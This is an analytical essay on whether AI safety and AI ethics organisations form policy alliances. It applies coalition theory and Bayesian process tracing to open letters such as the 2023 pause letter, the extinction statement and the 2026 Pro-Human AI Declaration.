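The political scientist Paul Sabatier found explanations like these too narrow. He and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, and scholars have since applied it around the world. According to the handbook chapter *Paul A. Sabatier, “An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change”*, the framework's premise is that people enter politics to turn their beliefs into action, not merely to serve their material interests.

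Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three levels of the beliefs people use to make sense of a political world too complicated to follow in full.

- **Deep core beliefs** are basic values that apply to every subject, such as how much weight to give to liberty, equality or people not yet born.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply those values to one field. In AI, they include whether loss of control or concentrated corporate power is the main danger, and whether companies can be trusted to regulate themselves.
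- **Secondary beliefs** concern the means, such as how large a model must be before a law covers it, or how often an auditor should visit.

Policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Weible and Nohrstedt define coalitions by shared policy core beliefs and patterns of coordination. Two organisations that both distrust industry self-regulation should therefore be able to work together even if they disagree about the right size threshold, because they can bargain over the number. Agreement on the number should not be enough to unite organisations that disagree about whether government should restrain companies at all.

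The framework also explains why opponents think so badly of each other. It assumes that people remember losses better than gains and filter new information through what they already believe. This leads them to exaggerate both the power and the malice of their opponents, a tendency Sabatier and colleagues named the "devil shift". An ethics researcher prone to it would see the safety camp as a well-funded movement working for the AI companies, and a safety researcher would see the ethics camp as a clique determined to keep extinction off the agenda. But a hostile description is a devil shift only if it is exaggerated, and some complaints, such as the ethics camp's that its rivals have more money, could be true.

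The devil shift resembles the out-group hostility that social identity theory predicts, but it stems from disagreement over policy. It should therefore weaken between organisations on the same side of a bill, and both camps should judge most harshly the companies and investors who oppose regulation. If two organisations that agree on policy still demonise each other, the identity account explains their hostility better.

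The accounts also predict different alliances. If a safety organisation and an ethics organisation both believe companies must open their models to outside inspection, the belief account predicts that they will ally, while the identity account predicts that their membership of different camps will keep them apart. If two safety organisations disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to publish a powerful model, the identity account predicts that loyalty will hold them together, while the belief account predicts that the disagreement will divide them.

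Belief is harder to separate from interest, because a nonprofit's goals are mostly beliefs about what would make the world better. The difference shows when a position would hurt the group, or when another group offers a trade. A group that follows its beliefs will support a measure it thinks is good even if that annoys a funder, and will refuse to campaign for one it thinks is harmful, whatever it is offered in return. A group that follows its interests will weigh what it could gain or lose in both cases.

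The belief account also has a weakness, because its predictions depend heavily on how broadly an analyst words the policy core. The camps share the belief that AI companies need binding rules, but not the belief that the main danger is loss of control. An analyst who chooses the wording after seeing who signed a letter can therefore explain any alliance or quarrel. AI is also a young policy field. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025), writing in Jenkins-Smith and Weible's *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, note that research on the framework leaves it largely unclear how people organise in new policy fields, probably because their beliefs there are not yet settled. In 2023, some organisations may have found allies before working out their views on frontier models.

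### Arguments that the camps want the same policies

Both accounts predict that the camps will cooperate more when their goals overlap more. Several writers have argued that these goals overlap a good deal, some of them years before the pause letter. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) wrote about researchers with "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, a division close to the one between ethics and safety. They proposed that the two communities use incompletely theorised agreements, a device from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Such agreements suit urgent shared problems when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. Stix and Maas credit them with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

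Stix and Maas suggested four subjects for agreements of this kind: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people think. Someone worried about present harm may want the last of these because companies already profit from steering people's behaviour, while someone worried about the far future may want it because a government could one day use AI to fix its own values in place permanently. The two could draft the same clause without discussing either reason. On military AI, Stix and Maas could point to years of collaboration, in which the Future of Life Institute had taken part.

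Their historical evidence is thinner. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, with two successes: the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on standards for recombinant DNA work, and the network of scientists who helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Three chosen cases can't show that unity caused the better results. The biologists at Asilomar were also setting rules for their own laboratories, which is easier than persuading a legislature to regulate other people's companies.

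Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement that leaves its underlying reasons unsettled may collapse when the technology changes and the parties discover that they meant different things. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They considered the worst outcome to be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything. They recommended tying every agreement to a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with named tests. A joint letter in favour of "safe and ethical AI" would therefore be poor evidence that the camps agree.

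A more ambitious argument circulated among effective altruists around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The argument was that both camps face harm from the same source, a handful of companies that make decisions affecting everyone with almost no accountability. On this view, the companies are using talk of superintelligence to excuse the damage they do now if their systems are crude text predictors, and are risking everyone's lives if the systems are close to superintelligence. In either case the remedy is to slow the companies down, reduce the hype and bring in public scrutiny, so the camps should form a broad political coalition while continuing to disagree about the science.

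In advocacy coalition framework terms, this offers both camps a new policy core belief about power. Sceptics objected, with good reason, that both camps may favour testing AI systems but would quarrel over which tests to run, and that each might stop saying things that embarrassed its allies. The size of the danger also matters, because somebody who expects AI to go on producing biased decisions and bad products could reasonably think that the benefits outweigh the harm and that better rules are enough, while somebody who expects extinction could not. Defenders replied that they were addressing people who already thought the present course too dangerous. That answers the objection for a campaign to restrain companies in general, but the difference would matter again once the coalition had to decide how much slowing down was enough.

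Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide data on the narrower claim that the camps share research problems. They took the 163 papers in their collection that engaged seriously with the other field or combined ideas from both, and had a language model record which risks and remedies each paper discussed and with what attitude, then sort the results into 15 themes. No theme was significantly more common in one field's papers than in the other's. The most common theme was doubt about what safety tests can prove, which came up in about 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. Of the 1,254 attitudes recorded toward risks and remedies, 71% were endorsement, 26% were conditional acceptance and only 1.4% were disagreement.

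The low figure for disputes is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because researchers mostly write about the risks they believe in and the remedies they favour. The 163 papers are also the ones most likely to show common ground. Nobody independently checked the model's coding of themes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied research papers, and the researchers who wrote them may have no say in what a campaigning organisation signs.

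Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's category of "compartmentalized coexistence" fits policy coalitions better than the "critical bridging" they recommend. They put 72 of the 163 papers in this category, in which the fields share a space and divide up the work without arguing through their differences. They consider this shallow as scholarship but concede that it could help divided groups build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators. A bill's supporters only have to agree on its text and can still disagree about nearly everything else.

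### Six policies for both camps

In August 2024, Arnold and Toner published *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. They argued that feuding between "doomers" and "ethicists" was weakening the opposition to technology lobbyists. One investor's manifesto had already listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the same heading, "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner named six policies that they thought each camp could accept for its own reasons. The right-hand column below adds a question that each proposal leaves open.

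| Policy | What Arnold and Toner proposed | What the camps could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector capacity | Better pay, faster hiring and proper funding for the agencies that oversee AI | Whether the money goes to civil rights regulators or to experts on frontier models |
| Measurement | Public investment in reproducible measures of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose | Whether to measure discrimination or dangerous capabilities first |
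| Third-party audits | Independent certification of at least some systems that federal agencies buy, and a public body to oversee the auditors | What auditors must look for |
| Incident tracking | A public system for recording AI incidents, with government funding and powers to investigate | Whether a wrongly refused welfare claim counts as an incident |
| Disclosure | A duty on developers of high-stakes AI to reveal such things as training data, internal test results and risk management | Whether employers and agencies that use AI must disclose anything |
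| Liability | Developers pay for damage caused by unreasonably risky or harmful AI | Whether the developer of an open model pays for what strangers do with it |

Incident tracking records what has gone wrong, whoever notices it, while disclosure requires a company to report what it knows about its system even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A bill can include one without the other, so a count of alliances should treat them separately.

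Arnold and Toner drew on their own research and on conversations with advocates from across the field, but they named no organisation that had endorsed the list, so it is best treated as a forecast. The forecast is right about a policy if organisations from both camps support a concrete measure on it, and joint support is stronger evidence than separate support. It is wrong if one camp openly opposes a measure that the other promotes. If no concrete measure on a policy comes up, the forecast for that policy remains untested. The EU AI Act and most of the argument over California's SB 1047 came before the article, so the fairest tests are the bills of 2025 and later.

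Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures give some reason for caution about expecting an alliance on audits and incident tracking. Of the safety papers that tried hardest to combine the two fields, 13 of 38 discussed public oversight, which includes audits and incident reporting, compared with only 1 of the 21 comparable ethics papers. Ethics papers that attacked the safety field discussed it more often, in 7 of 26 cases. The numbers are small, and ethics researchers have written a great deal about auditing elsewhere, but they may not see it as something to build with safety researchers.

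### What the two accounts predict

The interest and belief accounts predict many of the same alliances. Where they differ, the reasons organisations give for signing a statement will matter as much as whether they sign it.

1. **Partners will change with the measure.** An organisation that follows its interests picks whoever can help with the bill in front of it. A safety group might work with a union on protection for whistleblowers and with biologists on pandemic risk, and owe neither anything afterwards. The belief account expects fewer changes, and only when a new bill raises a different core question. The move from a frontier AI bill to one on hiring software would qualify. If the camps kept the same partners on both, the identity account would gain.

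2. **Organisations will stay silent where they have no stake.** On the interest account, a safety organisation should ignore most bills on facial recognition, and an ethics organisation should ignore most bills on biological weapons, without hostility on either side. Silence supports this prediction only weakly, since it has so many possible causes. Party politics may also draw groups into fights that aren't theirs. In a Niskanen Center interview from 2025, the political scientist Jesse Crosson said that most interest groups' positions lay near the political centre from the 1970s to the 1990s, unlike the two poles now familiar in American politics. A group that identifies with one pole might endorse its allies' bills out of solidarity.

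3. **Trades will appear in the text of bills.** A frontier AI bill might carry a provision that the ethics camp wants and the safety camp could do without; CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in California, is a possible example. A mixed bill alone doesn't prove a trade, because its sponsor may simply have wanted both parts. Better evidence would be an organisation that joined after the provision went in, or left when it came out. The belief account allows a trade over details but not one that requires a group to promote something it thinks harmful.

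4. **Camps will split where their members' interests or beliefs differ.** Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are the likeliest cause. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety research treats them mainly as a risk of misuse, while ethics research also asks who controls AI and who can afford it. But an ethics organisation that works on fake sexual images may want limits on open models, and a safety researcher who needs to look inside a model may want them available. If interests decide, organisations that build on open models, or take money from those who do, should resist restrictions whichever camp they belong to. If beliefs decide, the dividing line should run between those who most fear misuse and those who most fear a few companies in control. Group loyalty would predict that each camp stays together on the question.

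## How an alliance can count for or against each account

An alliance between AI safety and AI ethics organisations favours the interest account over the identity account only if the alliance is more likely when the interest account is true than when the identity account is true. Similarly, a joint letter that the interest account predicts gives no reason to choose between that account and the belief account if both make the letter equally likely.

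Political scientists use this reasoning in process tracing, which explains a single case by asking what each rival explanation would lead one to expect at every step. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, base it on the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if one account is true, divided by its probability if a rival account is true. The rule for changing one's mind is then short:

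odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio also depends on which rival explanation the analyst uses for comparison. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the crime scene. The glove is weak evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. They therefore advise comparing named rival explanations instead of asking whether one explanation is true or false.

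### Two letters with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst thinks the identity and interest accounts equally likely to begin with. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

A safety organisation and an ethics organisation sign a joint letter in the same week that their staff attack each other in the press. An analyst thinks there was a 10% chance of such a letter if the identity account is true and a 40% chance if the interest account is true. The letter is four times as likely under the interest account, so the odds in favour of that account rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or from 50% to 80%.

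Now suppose the two organisations sign a letter against a bill that would wipe out laws both campaigned for. The analyst puts the chance of this at 60% under the identity account and 75% under the interest account. The ratio is only 1.25, so the probability of the interest account rises from 50% to about 56%.

Even the letter signed during the quarrel may not distinguish the interest account from the belief account. If both give the letter a 40% chance, and all three accounts start out equally likely, identity falls from 33% to 11% while interest and belief each rise to 44%. Separating those two requires a case where their predictions differ, such as an organisation that campaigns for a rule it considers harmful because another group has promised something in return.

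Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The letter signed during the quarrel is worth 6 decibels and the letter against the common opponent about 1. One decibel is roughly the smallest difference anyone can judge reliably. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. Five letters, each with a ratio of 4, would reach 30 decibels, but only if each was still as surprising once the analyst knew about the others. That is unlikely when one organiser sends all five to the same mailing list. Once both camps have signed the first, the second is quite likely on any account, so five letters from one campaign may be worth little more than one.

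These numbers are partly arbitrary, as Fairfield and Charman concede. An analyst who gave the letter during the quarrel a 30% chance under the identity account would get a ratio of 1.33, and the letter would be only weak evidence. Writing the figure down at least lets other people dispute it. The accounts can also hold at the same time, since an organisation may dislike the other camp and still calculate what it would gain from an alliance. It is therefore more useful to compare claims about which consideration mostly decides who works with whom.

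### The common-opponent problem

The low ratio for the letter against a common opponent was invented, but there are good reasons to expect a low one. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews several kinds of theory in which people cooperate more when they face the same enemy. In one, the threat makes each party's effort more critical, and in another, the parties form a coalition against a rival in a contest. Both are close to the interest account. The belief account predicts the same cooperation whenever the opponent's plan conflicts with a belief that both camps hold.

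The identity account can also explain an alliance. *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*, an SPSP article by the psychologist Felicitas Flade, describes experiments in which people read statements by several speakers and later tried to remember who had made each one. Mixing up two Black speakers, or two women, suggests that the reader was sorting the speakers by race or sex. People made fewer of these mistakes when the speakers discussed a common threat, such as terrorism or disease, than when they discussed daily life. The speakers didn't need to like each other or share a goal for this to happen. Two camps alarmed by the same bill might likewise start to pay less attention to who belongs to which camp.

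Real alliances have the same ambiguity. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) describes how Cleveland chapters of the National Organization for Women that had been divided along class lines united when opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. The chapters each stood to lose something, agreed about abortion, and may have come to feel like one group.

The end of such an alliance is not much clearer evidence than its formation. Van Dyke and Amos also cite an American antiwar coalition that dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its Democratic members had regarded Republican leadership as the source of the problem. The interest account can explain this by the threat having passed, and the identity account by party loyalty. A refusal to join would be more informative than either event. If every account makes it likely that an organisation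 with a lot to lose will accept an invitation, a refusal needs explaining.

### Straws, hoops and smoking guns

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, names types of evidence by their strength. A straw in the wind makes an account slightly more or less plausible. An example is an ethics researcher mocking a safety organisation online a week before the researcher's employer chooses not to sign that organisation's letter. An account must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but passing doesn't confirm it. For the interest account to pass, an organisation that spent months on a bill must have had something to gain from it. A smoking gun strongly confirms an account, but its absence does little to weaken the account. For the identity account, it might be an email in which a director accepts every line of a letter but refuses to sign because of who else has signed.

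The same clue can belong to more than one category. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If the knife is extremely unusual, it is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse, but if it is only somewhat unusual, it is a straw in the wind. The director's email would similarly be weaker evidence if the director had also complained about the wording to somebody else. Fairfield and Charman consider the categories unnecessary, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They point out that one published illustration of a smoking gun has a likelihood ratio of just 4.

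They also recommend treating testimony as evidence that somebody said something, not as evidence that it is true. A director who dislikes the other camp has good reason to give a policy reason in public, so such an explanation is likely under all three accounts. An admission of dislike is much stronger evidence, because it embarrasses the person who makes it.

### What a missing name can mean

Organisations stay off open letters for many reasons, some of which they have written into their rules. Campaigners still often treat an absence as a statement of position. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) described a press release about the extinction statement that pointedly noted the lack of signatories from Meta.

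River Network's *Sample Sign On Procedure* (2019), a template for environmental groups, lets an organisation decline a letter because the issue is outside its goals, the tone is wrong or the language seems alarmist. An ethics organisation with a similar rule might turn down a letter about extinction regardless of who else had signed it. The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases' *Advocacy Policy* (2025) allows it to sign only letters from a partner organisation or a coalition it belongs to, and at least three members of its executive committee must approve in time. The League of Women Voters of Minnesota sometimes needs approval from its national body before it can join a letter on a specific federal bill, according to its *Policies & Guidance*. None of these rules were written for AI, but a group with similar approval rules could easily miss a letter that circulates for two days.

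An organisation may also never consider joining. Van Dyke and Amos describe feminist organisations in Berlin that stayed out of a strike by day care workers because they were busy with other issues, and nobody with ties to both movements made the case to them.

Even a proven refusal needn't show hostility between the camps, because people also refuse their own side. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes an effort to collect signatures from people who have done technical research on AI safety, some of whom declined although they agreed with the statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular in the safety camp, the writer admits refusing to sign the 2023 pause letter because they thought it deeply flawed, though they were glad it existed.

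### Who gets asked, and who counts

An organiser's decisions about who may sign can make a letter look tribal. Suppose a safety organisation invites 20 safety groups and 2 ethics groups, and half of each accept. The letter has ten safety signatories and one ethics signatory, although both camps accepted at the same rate. CCD, a Washington coalition of national disability organisations, tells its members to let state and local groups sign only in extremely rare cases, because their names would dilute the coalition's brand (CCD 2019). Someone who counted only signatures might conclude that local groups didn't care.

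Organisers also tend to ask people they know. Van Dyke and Amos report that past collaborations and the personal connections of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American war in Iraq. Personal ties are a rival explanation to all three accounts. If safety campaigners mostly have friends who work in safety, their letters will mainly reach safety organisations, even if nobody feels loyal to a camp.

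A long list of signatories may reflect the letter's content more than the signatories' relations with each other. *Building Coalitions*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, advises organisers to limit a letter to one to three points and notes that broader, less controversial positions sometimes attract larger coalitions.

Individuals' signatures should be treated separately from organisations'. *List of Key Terms*, a glossary for research on public comments to government agencies, counts a comment as an organisation's only if the text claims to represent the organisation; an employee's use of letterhead is not enough. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them. These checks help to confirm that a signature is real, but not that the signatory's employer agrees with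 the letter. A citation is even weaker evidence of support. Some researchers cited in the pause letter criticised it, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's Max Tegmark replied in the article that when the institute cites people, it claims their support only for that sentence.

Box-Steffensmeier and Christenson (2014), in *The evolution and formation of amicus curiae networks*, mapped alliances among American interest groups by linking those that had signed the same brief to the Supreme Court between 1930 and 2009. They left individuals out. Their interviews suggested that signing a brief often takes substantial negotiation, so a shared brief is probably better evidence of cooperation than a letter that a director can approve by email.

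Any count also depends on how hard-to-place organisations such as Encode, Mozilla and the trade unions are classified. There are also few episodes to count. *CHORUS*, a dataset on lobbying in American states, contains more than 13 million positions on bills in 17 legislatures over 25 years, whereas the dispute between the two AI camps involves a handful of letters and bills, many with the same organisations. A single well-documented refusal or trade may therefore be more informative than a percentage.

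### Signatory overlap

Signatory overlap measures how far two letters share their supporters. It is the number of organisations on both letters, divided by the number of distinct organisations on either:

signatory overlap = organisations on both letters ÷ (organisations on letter A + organisations on letter B − organisations on both letters)

Suppose 12 organisations sign a letter on reporting rules for AI developers, 10 sign a letter on protecting whistleblowers, and 4 of them sign both. There are 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 distinct organisations, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 18, or 22%.

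A difference in size between two letters limits their overlap. If one letter has 40 signatories and another has 10, the overlap cannot exceed 25%, even if all 10 signatories of the shorter letter also signed the longer one. Overlap also doesn't show whether the camps cooperated. Two letters signed by the same six safety organisations have an overlap of 100%, even though no ethics organisation signed either. Each letter therefore needs a separate count of signatories from each camp.

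Little or no overlap between the signatories of letters on different subjects is not a sign of hostility, because each letter attracts groups that work on its subject. A letter on biological weapons will attract groups that work on pandemics, and a letter on hiring software will attract trade unions and employment lawyers.

A fair test compares the overlap in signatories between the camps with the overlap within one camp. Suppose ethics organisations' letters on hiring software and facial recognition share 8% of their signatories, while a safety letter and an ethics letter on different subjects share 6%. The camps then look hardly more divided from each other than the ethics camp is within itself. The identity account predicts low overlap even when two letters make the same demand in the same month, so low overlap in that case is stronger evidence for it, although one organiser may not have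 invited the other's supporters.

### Four questions for the evidence

The best evidence on whether public hostility prevents joint signatures is a letter signed by organisations that were attacking each other at the time. A joint letter from two groups that took no part in the quarrel is weak evidence either way.

Finding out whether partners change with the measure requires following the same organisations from one measure to another and checking whether the subject changed as well as the partners.

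**Does each camp work for the other's bills?** Work here means drafting, sponsoring or testifying, not just being listed as a supporter. The distinction matters especially for the belief account, because Van Dyke and Amos found that casual alliances can manage with less shared ideology than close ones. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league all fought for clean food while disagreeing about why it mattered. Drafting a bill together is therefore stronger evidence of shared belief than signing the same letter.

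Under all three accounts, a common opponent should bring many organisations into an alliance, so the useful evidence is which ones stayed out, what they had at stake and what reason they gave.

| Question | Identity account | Interest account | Belief account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does public hostility prevent joint signatures? | Usually, even when both camps accept the text, unless they already share a name | Only if being seen together costs an organisation more than the letter is worth to it | Only if the quarrel is about the core beliefs behind the policy |
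| Do partners change with the measure? | No, each camp keeps its own partners | Yes, often | Only when a measure raises a different core question |
| Does each camp work for the other's bills? | Rarely, even when it agrees with them | Only if the bill also serves its goals or it gets something in return | Yes, if the bill fits its beliefs, but never if it thinks the bill harmful |
| Does a common opponent bring everyone in? | Yes, if the threat makes the camps feel like one side | Yes, except those with little to lose | Yes, except those whose beliefs the opponent's plan doesn't offend |

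## Open letters: does public hostility prevent joint signatures?

The best-known quarrel between the AI safety and AI ethics camps began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Anyone could sign it, so the critics who published a reply had read the letter and chosen not to sign. Three years later, the institute published a declaration with different demands, and its signatories included trade unions, consumer groups and one of the sharpest critics of such letters.

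### The pause letter and the reply from DAIR

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. It has 31,810 signatures.

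The institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models, to support the claim that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity". The title compares such models to parrots because they produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. They published a reply on 31 March through DAIR, Gebru's institute.

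They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them endorsing tools that identify AI-generated media, which their own paper had proposed. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful parts. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and calls for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

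| Demand | Pause letter | DAIR reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to identify AI-generated content | Yes | Yes |
| Developers answer for the harm their systems do | Yes, through legal liability | Yes, as accountability for the builders |
| Transparency | As a goal for research and development | As a focus of regulation |
| A halt to training above the level of GPT-4 | Yes, for at least six months | No |
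| Tracking of large computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | No |
| Action against exploitative labour practices | No | Yes |

Gebru and her three co-authors didn't list every recommendation they accepted, so they may have agreed with more of the letter than the table shows. They still had good reason to reject its main demand, a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the pause would not stop anyone using systems already on the market. Those were the systems that worried Gebru and her co-authors. Even if every laboratory had complied, companies could have kept using the same biased models and badly treated data workers during the pause.

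The four also wrote in their reply that they were unsurprised the letter came from a "longtermist organization" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral priorities today. They associated the institute with hopes of enhancing human beings, colonising space and creating trillions of digital people, none of which the letter mentions. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many other experts had pointed to the longtermism of the letter's supporters, and that critics trace the philosophy to the eugenics movement.

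The identity account predicts that people will judge a text by the group behind it. But longtermism is also a belief about what matters most, and people who reject it have a policy reason to distrust the priorities of those who hold it. Mitchell raised other objections with Reuters. She thought that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the largest donor the institute listed for 2021, and it gave about €3.5 million according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk also signed the letter.

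Only one of these two texts is hostile to the other side. The institute cited the ethics researchers as authorities, which suggests it was not trying to deny their expertise.

A fair test of the identity account would have been to offer the four authors a short letter from the institute that asked only for watermarks and liability, but nobody did. They objected to the pause letter's picture of "powerful digital minds" as well as to its source, and they would probably have refused to sign over that picture whoever had written the letter. Their remark about longtermism explains the tone of their reply better than it explains their refusal.

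### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy. According to Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky told a reporter that the sentence sounded true whether one thought the problem was more or less under control or expected AI to kill everyone, which made it "a tent large enough to include me". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter explained that the more a statement says, the more likely it is that someone the organisers want as a signatory will disagree.

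The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also counted ethicists among the signatories. The prominent names closest to the ethics camp included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who later worked with Gyevnár on a comparison of the two fields' papers, and Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI. They signed as individuals, so even on a generous classification their signatures show only that some people who worked on responsible AI could accept the statement, not that any ethics organisation allied with the Center.

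Others rejected the statement the same day. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own, although reckless or malicious people using AI could do the same damage much sooner. They distrusted the industry leaders who had signed, who were well placed to gain power from AI and had proposed rules that would strengthen their position. They also argued that anyone who believed extinction was close should be shutting down data centres, while anyone who thought it distant should put the harms already happening first.

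The essay rejects the statement, but it doesn't prove that the three turned down an invitation, because it isn't known whether the Center had asked them to sign. It is still useful evidence because nearly all of it is about the statement itself. Lazar and colleagues attacked no signatories for their position except the heads of the industry. They accepted that extreme risks should be part of the discussion, and asked whether a democratic majority wanted such systems at all.

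Meredith Whittaker was less patient. She had organised Google workers against a military contract, and by 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app. She told Fast Company that people would know the statement wasn't "just theater" when the executives quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres. She compared them to an American president asking somebody to please issue an executive order. The AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn* identifies her as the institute's chief adviser, which gives her the closest tie of any future signatory to the core of the ethics camp.

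Whittaker also complained that the statement distracted from harms such as lost jobs and violations of privacy. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected similar complaints from that summer. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute thought claims about extinction were redirecting the whole conversation about responsible AI. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a company that sells language models, also called such debates a distraction, so the complaint is a poor test of who belongs to the ethics camp.

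Keeping the statement to one sentence helped the Center get signatures from people who disagreed about how likely extinction was. It didn't help with people who thought extinction should be a lower priority, because the sentence was a claim about priorities. The pause letter made the same disputed claim but also included several requests that ethics researchers supported, which the Center's statement left out.

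### Joint texts after the quarrel

The quarrel didn't end joint letters. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, calling for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Encode Justice's founding purpose places it on the ethics side, but its later work doesn't clearly do so. Either way, the DAIR reply came from a different organisation, and the joint letter doesn't show that DAIR would have signed.

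Officials from the Center for AI Safety later signed a declaration in something closer to the ethics camp's vocabulary. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* reports that its signatories pledged to develop AI in line with human rights, privacy and fairness. Its sponsors were the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, who had overseen the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Officials from Alibaba and IBM also signed, and wording that suits both large technology companies and their critics probably doesn't commit anyone to much.

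In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, although its website dates the text to 22 September. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The requirement for public support is close to the question Lazar and colleagues had asked about a democratic majority. It also gives people who doubt that superintelligence is possible a reason to sign, since they may still object to companies pursuing it without asking the public.

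The statement has 134,015 signatures. The first signatories the institute publicised included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. An organiser chooses such names to impress newspapers, so we can't tell from them how many ethics researchers signed.

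### The New Orleans declaration

The institute's next text did recruit organisations. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) uses participants' accounts to describe how about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else was coming. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited those who spoke to Nguyen. The attendees included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and allies of Trump. The institute kept the AI industry out because Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had seen corporate interests come to dominate similar meetings.

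The text that came out of the meeting carries the dates 26 to 28 January. The institute announced it on 4 March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the coalition wrote it over several workshops and then ratified it in New Orleans. It has 33 principles under five themes:

- keeping humans in charge;
- avoiding concentration of power;
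- protecting the human experience, which mostly concerns children, families and addictive chatbots;
- human agency and liberty;
- responsibility and accountability for AI companies.

The clause headed "No Superintelligence Race" repeats the previous autumn's ban, with the same two conditions. The declaration also opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts, and calls for personal data rights and criminal penalties for some executives. Nguyen reports that 94% of those present approved even the least popular position. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but Tegmark's team had chosen the guests, and people who expected to dislike the result could have declined to attend.

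Organisations that signed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had to agree only with "the spirit" of its 33 principles, and the institute put its own name to the preamble. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work. Signing the declaration is a smaller commitment than drafting a bill together, although the workshops required more effort than emailing a signature.

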